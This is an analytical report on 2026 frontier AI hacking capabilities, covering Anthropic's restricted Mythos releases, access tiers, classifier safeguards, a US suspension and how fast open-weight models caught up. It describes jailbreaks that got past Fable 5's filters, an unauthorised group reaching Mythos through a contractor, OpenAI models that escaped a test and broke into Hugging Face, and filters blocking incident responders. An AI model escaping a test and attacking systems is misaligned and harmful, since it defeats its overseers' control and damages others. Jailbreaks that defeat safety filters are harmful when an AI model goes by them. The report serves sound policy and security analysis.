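Another explanation for the limited release is that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. The leaked draft described the model as expensive to run, and Anthropic had said it could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder. A company short of chips has to limit access, and citing danger looks better than admitting it can't meet demand. Rivals with chips to spare would benefit if customers believed this explanation.

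A shortage of computing capacity could explain why Anthropic had few customers, but not the terms it set for them. A company concerned only about capacity could have raised the price or started a waiting list. Anthropic instead chose organisations that maintain important software and made them agree to use the model only for defence. The public release of Fable 5 in June, with safeguards, fits the condition Anthropic had set in April, but Anthropic could also have released it then because it had just obtained more chips. Both reasons could easily have led to the same decision, and only Anthropic's records of its computing capacity could show how much each mattered.

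### What makes a seller's warning credible

A warning from the company selling a model is weaker evidence of danger the more likely the company would be to issue it if it were false. For example, someone might put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 50 per cent, and expect the company to issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real. If the company would also issue one 60 per cent of the time when there was no danger, a warning should raise that person's estimate only to 60 per cent. If it would issue a false warning only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent.

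A company is less likely to issue a false warning if doing so is expensive. Anthropic gave up sales, promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The free use probably cost it less than $100 million, because that figure is based on the prices it charges customers. Anthropic also gained publicity, and if it was short of chips, it gave up fewer sales than it seems. The expense is therefore modest evidence in Anthropic's favour.

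The record on independent access is better, at least for exploits. AISI and XBOW tested the model themselves, and the ExploitBench team checked the transcripts. Anthropic still decided who got access, and Epoch AI cautions that partners who received free credits are not neutral. Stenberg, who turned out to be a critic, never got to use the model himself. By contrast, anyone could check Fort's experiment, and Brower soon found a weakness in it.

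Anthropic's claim about exploits was specific enough to be proved wrong. In its Firefox test, Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, so a new test showing the two models about level would have been strong evidence against the claim. Anthropic's claim about finding flaws was vaguer. It cited "thousands" of serious flaws, but that number doesn't show how many an older model would have found for the same money, which is what critics and defenders have mostly been arguing about.

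The launch announcement gave no date by which its prediction could be proved wrong, but Cheng and colleagues later gave a range for when such models would be widely available, which works out as 22 November 2026 to 22 May 2027. Graham predicted in May that "within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. Both forecasts are about capability. But Anthropic gave no date or number for the attacks it feared, so no outcome could clearly show that it had overstated the harm.

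## April to November 2026: restricted access in practice

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it named eleven outside partners, including technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Members could search their own code and open-source programs for flaws, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that a system's owner has agreed to. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge members $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated.

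On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

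Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, about one in a thousand of them had access in June. The share of software covered was much larger, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits.

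Anthropic also made a clearer forecast than it had in April. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027) and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards.

### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone but restricted what the model would do for each user. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, illustrates the three levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. If an ordinary user asks for an exploit, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. It writes the exploit for a vetted defender, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refuses to test it on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber,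 a version for selected defenders of critical infrastructure, will do that.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. Even so, The Decoder reported that it performed about as well as Mythos on cyberattack benchmarks. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to log in with a phishing-resistant method, since anyone who stole such an account would get the same abilities.

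OpenAI's approach reached many more people. By April it was expanding its programme to thousands of defenders, while Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations. But OpenAI depended more on its filters, because anyone who got past them could use the full capabilities of a model sold to the public. AISI had found a general way around the filters on GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. Anthropic avoided this risk in April by not releasing any version of Mythos to the public.

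### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by releasing one new model as two products. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had the hacking safeguards lifted, was available to Glasswing members. Anthropic charged the same for both, $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model generated. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much.

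A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for such a release. Now it said its safeguards were ready, and Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in them. Anthropic's decision to settle for very broad filters may partly explain the change. In the earlier post it had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it admitted that Fable 5's would block many harmless requests.

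The main safeguard is a set of classifiers. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The same happens if someone seems to be attempting distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic said this switch happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

For hacking, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories:

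| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, extortion, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
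| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to break-ins | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The rule on finding flaws is based on marginal risk. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding a flaw only if other widely available models could not find it, so Fable should be allowed to find more flaws as rival models improve. This is hard to apply because a classifier would have to judge, before anyone has found the flaw, whether other models could find it.

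Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so someone who finds a small weakness may get only an answer that Anthropic would have been willing to give anyway. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities, is much more serious. Outside testers found none in over 1,000 hours of a programme that rewarded successful attacks, but AISI made progress towards one during a short initial test.

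Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop casual misuse, but a determined attacker can keep changing the request. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have got around the safeguards with a prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak.

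### Vetting and monitoring

Anthropic at first had two routes for defenders. Glasswing members got Mythos, while other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to the second group too, divided the programme into three tiers, and moved Glasswing members into the highest tier.

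| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
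| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the evidence applicants need. Individuals must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm can submit an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

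Organisations in the two higher tiers must also confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic seems to rely largely on their word, so a careless applicant could weaken the whole arrangement. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

In August Anthropic also gave more people the benefits of Mythos without letting them instruct it directly. Through a service called Claude Security, business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they could not ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the service depends on customers scanning only code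 they are responsible for.

Anthropic keeps all requests to Mythos-class models and their answers for 30 days by default, including those of business customers. One step in an attack may look harmless on its own, but the record lets Anthropic examine the whole sequence of requests. The company promised to log every time an employee views the data, not to train new models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

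Many companies do not want a supplier to hold details of their unfixed flaws. Anthropic is therefore developing a system that would run automated checks on data in the customer's own storage. Until it is ready, some vetted customers who already had an exemption can use Mythos without the 30-day record, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has less to examine if something goes wrong with those customers, so it has to rely more on vetting.

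### The government suspends Fable and Mythos

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to leading models. Participation was voluntary, and access would last up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models.

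Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

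Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology a foreign military could use for intelligence. A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards triggered the restrictions. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

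In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day, and said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with such a weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

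Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Willison suspected the government had missed that Fable was more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a flaw into an attack.

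These comparisons are good evidence that the Amazon technique did not unlock anything new, although Anthropic ran them itself. They do not rule out a better technique. The government could reasonably have worried that one failure of the safeguards pointed to more serious ones, but Lutnick's letter did not make that argument, and the worry would have been a reason to test the safeguards further.

### Was it legal?

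Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain. Under US rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. An engineer who shows secret source code to a foreign colleague, for example, may be exporting it. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not the model's weights or code.

The government could argue that foreigners might use those answers to train a copy, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic itself had warned about. According to the essay, however, the rules already exempt a similar case. A company can give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without it counting as an export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it towards the source code. The rule Lutnick cited also applied to military intelligence in a limited set of countries,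 including China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

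### How access returned

The government allowed the less guarded model back into use first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This makes sense if the main concern was who might use the model's hacking ability, because Anthropic knew which organisations would use Mythos, while Fable was open to strangers who might get around its safeguards.

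The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. The Commerce Department's testing centre tried both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is less clear why the government needed to take the model offline.

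Anthropic promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for current and future releases. It also promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say what would count as such a change, and did not promise the company notice or a hearing.

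Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The scale combines four scores:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could find it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would score 0 because every security scanner can detect it.

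Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that technique would probably score 0 too. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of the dispute that led to the scale's creation. Agreeing on such a measure in advance would still be useful, because a government and a developer would not have to argue about what counts as serious while a model is offline.

### Who decides on a release

In April, Anthropic voluntarily withheld Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the government had removed one model from public sale, decided which organisations could have another, and asked OpenAI to limit access to its new GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to start with government-approved partners and expand access in the following weeks (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

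Developers still decide when a model is ready and design its safeguards, but since June they have known that the government can stop a release without warning. Spencer Fane argues that this made the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. A company that can lose its best product within 90 minutes has a strong reason to accept a government request.

The change also gave the United States more say over which foreigners could defend themselves with these models. In June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. It was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners, whom it had been recruiting weeks earlier.

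### Can enough defenders use the head start?

The case for restricting a model like Mythos holds only if defenders can act before attackers have the same ability, the developer can keep attackers out until then, and the people it excludes lose less than everyone gains.

The best argument for the first is that a small number of organisations maintain a large share of the world's important software. Glasswing members reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, but the members were well placed to get fixes to many people at once.

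Most defenders still lacked access. A hospital may run old or unusual software that no Glasswing member maintains, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Tech Brew (2026) reported that even CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not have Mythos Preview when an unauthorised group was already using it. Claude Security and the October tiers partly addressed this problem, but only four to six months after the warning. Anthropic had said in June that rivals might need only six months to catch up.

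Restricting access also gave Anthropic power over competition among security firms, because early access could give CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over rivals that Anthropic did not choose. Any developer that limits access has to decide who gets it, but published rules make the choice less arbitrary than private invitations do. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. In November, Anthropic was still running the programme, and the government was helping to choose users for the top tier.

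### Can a developer keep attackers out?

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview failed on the first day. A small group on the chat service Discord told Bloomberg that it had gained access on 7 April. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used previously leaked information about the company's practices to guess where the model was located. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since then and still had access about two weeks later. It had apparently not carried out any cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence that its own systems had been affected.

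The leak was less serious than the 2023 leak of LLaMA because the group could use Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. But if the group's account is right, neither the access controls nor the monitoring stopped it for two weeks. A more careful attacker could have found and exploited many flaws in that time.

As with LLaMA, adding members makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent 1 per cent risk of a leak, the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Anthropic therefore has to weigh wider protection against a higher risk of unauthorised use. Its later rules on logins, devices and numbers of users should reduce each organisation's risk of a leak, but they exclude small teams that cannot meet them.

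However well a lab controls access to its own model, it can't stop rivals from releasing theirs. By late June OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Access to GPT-5.5-Cyber was also restricted, so the same ability was not available to everyone. But OpenAI's progress showed that Anthropic could not decide alone how long the head start would last.

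A rival's release reduces both the benefit and the harm of restricting a model. Suppose that withholding a model prevents ten serious attacks a month but allows four that excluded defenders could have stopped with it. The restriction then prevents a net six attacks a month, or 36 over six months. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model after one month, it prevents only six. Repairs that defenders made in the meantime would add a lasting benefit. If the restriction instead prevented four attacks a month and allowed ten, prolonging it would do more harm. Nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction on Mythos prevents or allows.

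### What the excluded lose

Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 per cent of sessions is an average over all users, so Fable's safeguards could affect some groups much more than others. If 2 per cent of sessions involve security work, Fable could fail in every one of them without pushing the average above 5 per cent. The safeguards also affected biologists heavily, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. It planned to give some biologists access through a separate vetted programme.

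Restricted access also makes it harder for researchers to check a developer's claims. In June, some independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. Anthropic had also secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research at launch. It reversed this policy within about a day, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Hidden limits are worse for testers than refusals, because a tester who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or has been limited.

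Restricted access can help with this if the developer gives independent testers a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with AISI. But the developer then chooses who tests its model. One security researcher told Axios that, as Chinese models improved, defenders without access to the best American models would have fewer ways to anticipate what was coming.

In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Safeguards on commercial AI models then hindered the company's investigation. The security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and malicious code. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article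 by DeepLearning.AI, the team had tried Claude Opus and Fable.

The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The team used the model to work out the order of events, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days, and complained that the commercial filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

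Anthropic had not meant to block this kind of work. Its list from the start of July classes analysing logs and responding to break-ins as benign. If Fable refused, that was a false alarm of the kind Anthropic had accepted in return for a larger safety margin. Vetting might have helped if Hugging Face had gone through it before the attack, but even the two-day target Anthropic set in October would be too slow for a company that applies during one.

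The case doesn't show that Anthropic should have released Mythos without safeguards. Hugging Face needed a model that could read attack records, and GLM-5.2 could do that without matching Mythos at writing exploits. Another reason to use an open-weight model was that running it privately kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials off other companies' servers. SC Media reported that Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

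But for this task, the filters had slowed a defender without keeping the ability from attackers, who could download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face had.

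## June to December 2026: how quickly open-weight models caught up

GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face ran on its own computers, came out in June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It could interpret attack records but was much worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. On 4 November, seven months after Anthropic's warning, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a far stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that Kimi attacked simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and called it the first open-weight model to reach that level.

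### How a capability spreads

Other developers can reach the same ability independently. Sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Axios described as nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. OpenAI must have done most of the training before it knew what Mythos Preview could do, so withholding Mythos Preview can't have slowed this kind of development much.

Later developers can also catch up more cheaply. Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of general data, which is the expensive part, and then improve it through post-training, for example by rewarding it for completing tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company kept the same base model and said that "every gain comes from post-training". Moonshot did much the same with K3.1 Pro, which followed Kimi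 K3 by about three months. A company that already has a good base model can therefore add a lot of hacking ability without training a new one.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is another shortcut. The Decoder suggested that it might explain why Kimi K3 did well on ordinary benchmarks in July but was bad at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few exploits. This is a guess, and K3 would have had the same weakness if Moonshot had not yet done the relevant post-training. Even if the guess is right, the filters did not hold Moonshot back for long, because K3.1 Pro was good at writing exploits by October.

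Someone who steals a model's weights needs no training at all and also escapes the filters that run on the developer's machines.

A rival that builds, distils or steals such a model may still keep it behind its own filters. The public gets the capability without restrictions when someone publishes the weights. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore includes the time a second developer takes to build a comparable model and then decide to publish it. Research can shorten the development time, but when the model is published depends on the company's choice and its government's rules.

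### Calculating the lag

For a given test, the lag is

lag = *t*(open) − *t*(closed)

where *t*(open) is the date of the open-weight model and *t*(closed) is the date of the first closed model that did at least as well.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months. On short tasks that each test a narrow hacking skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out on 5 February, four months before GLM-5.2's release in June. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, just under seven months before GLM-5.2.

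The measured lag also depends on the date of the calculation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability and found that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. Counted up to 3 December instead, the lag was 93 days. A lag counted up to the present grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If a new open-weight model came out every three months, and each matched a closed model released four months earlier, the lag counted this way would vary between four and seven months.

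Both versions of the calculation leave out the time a developer keeps a model to itself. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard about it. K3.1 Pro's weights arrived more than eight months after that date, compared with seven months after the public heard about Mythos Preview. The gap between the best model in existence and the best downloadable one is therefore larger than the published figures. The extra time doesn't give outside defenders more warning, because they can't prepare for a model they haven't heard of.

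### Why the last lag does not date the next one

AISI warned in July that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Two reasonable calculations gave very different dates for when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. Adding 4 to 7 months to the date of its announcement gave 7 August to 7 November 2026. But Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models continued along the old trend, they would take seven months longer and match it between March and June 2027.

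K3.1 Pro came out three days before the end of the earlier window. Nobody could have known in July which calculation would prove correct, and the next jump in capability may be harder to copy. A leading Chinese developer could also stop publishing its weights, which would increase the lag however good its models were.

Although the lag shortened, a rough calculation suggests that the difference in ability did not shrink, because models were improving faster. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its older estimate was that the length of tasks models could handle doubled every eight months. At that rate, a lag of eight months, the middle of the range, meant that closed models could handle tasks twice as long as open-weight models could. AISI's later estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 5.5 months,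 the middle of the July range, meant that closed models could handle tasks about 2.25 times as long (2^(5.5/4.7)).

### AISI's July tests

AISI tested narrow skills with 70 tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest requiring more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the February models at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found it comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

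On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 progressed as quickly as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, and the range of 4 to 7 months applies only to the best open-weight model at a given time.

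AISI gave the network tests less weight because it had only a few of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. The cause affects how dangerous the model is, because a person supervising it could redirect it but might not be able to supply a missing hacking skill.

The evidence that the gap had narrowed is thin. AISI did not publish its 2025 tests in detail, the old and new ranges overlap, and the new range is based on two models.

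Other measurements were close to AISI's. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the US government, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, described a study that put the earlier GLM-5 model 5.7 months behind. The study used 291 tasks, and ten professionals helped estimate how long each would take a person.

### Weak elicitation and cheap attempts

AISI did not use special tools or prompts to get the most out of the open-weight models, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly. People who download a model can work on it for as long as they like, and can also train it further. Any improvement they make would shorten the lag, but it may be small, since OpenAI barely improved gpt-oss's hacking when it tried this in 2025.

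Open-weight models were also far cheaper at the prices their developers advertised:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model of similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a task that both always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average cost of a task that both always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

An attempt at a simulated network that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 88 per cent (1 − 0.97⁷¹). A comparison that gives every model ten attempts does not reflect this advantage. However, a model that lacks a skill the attack needs will fail no matter how many attempts the attacker buys.

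### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI then tested the hosted model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They switched off the US models' safeguards to see what those models could do without them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting anything they asked.

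| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench: average score | 24% | 32% | 76% |

The 76 per cent figure comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so K3 scored 32 per cent without completing an exploit for any of the 41 flaws. On average, the leading US models succeeded in running their own code on 20 of the 41. Because K3 had no successes in 41, its true success rate on such flaws was probably below 7 per cent.

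K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI had drawn the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, when no other model could finish the test. By the time of the K3 assessment, four publicly released closed models had finished it, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of their ten attempts.

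K3's lag also depends on the milestone chosen. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and by that standard K3 was just over three months behind. But K3 averaged 17 steps, much closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22, and Opus 4.6 was already more than five months old. K3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview on complete exploits, so nobody could calculate a lag for that milestone.

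AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. CAISI estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more kinds of tasks for the other models.

### Were open-weight models further behind on hacking?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May figure was an average over the year so far, and Epoch AI compared the gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (16 October 2026) reported a longer lag for hacking.

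They used the index that Epoch AI had built in June from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Score on Epoch AI's hacking index |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (August), the best open-weight model | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 162 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 171 |

Part of the difference between the general lag of four months and the hacking lag of six to seven comes from the choice of dates. Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview, the first closed model in the table to pass 160, came out 6.3 months before Epoch AI published the comparison but 4.2 months before Z.ai's announcement. The hacking lag was about the same as the general one when counted to the announcement.

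Results from the US and British testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, don't settle the question either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. K3.1 Pro was probably further behind in hacking. Its general ability exceeded that of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and matched that of the newer Fable 5.1, but in AISI's hacking tests it was level with Mythos 5. Those tests didn't include Fable 5.1's restricted counterpart, so they don't show exactly how current K3.1 Pro's hacking ability was.

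Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a two-point difference between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 may mean very little.

GLM-5.3 could also build working exploits from Firefox's security fixes, which K3 had not managed in July. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave it fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It produced exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. One of them let an attacker copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. In March, Anthropic had spent about $4,000 to get two exploits from Opus 4.6, and those worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. The tasks were not identical, but an open-weight model had clearly surpassed what the best closed model could do eight months earlier.

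### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

By December AISI had built harder networks. It allowed up to 200 million tokens per attempt and switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three tests.

| Test | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 23 steps, starting inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | 3 of 10; average step 20 | 2 of 10; average step 19 |
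| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside, without passwords, and can reach only a vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network in which the testers planted no route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These networks are more realistic than The Last Ones, which had no antivirus software. But they still have no people or programs responding to the attack, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI did not test how well K3.1 Pro writes exploits.

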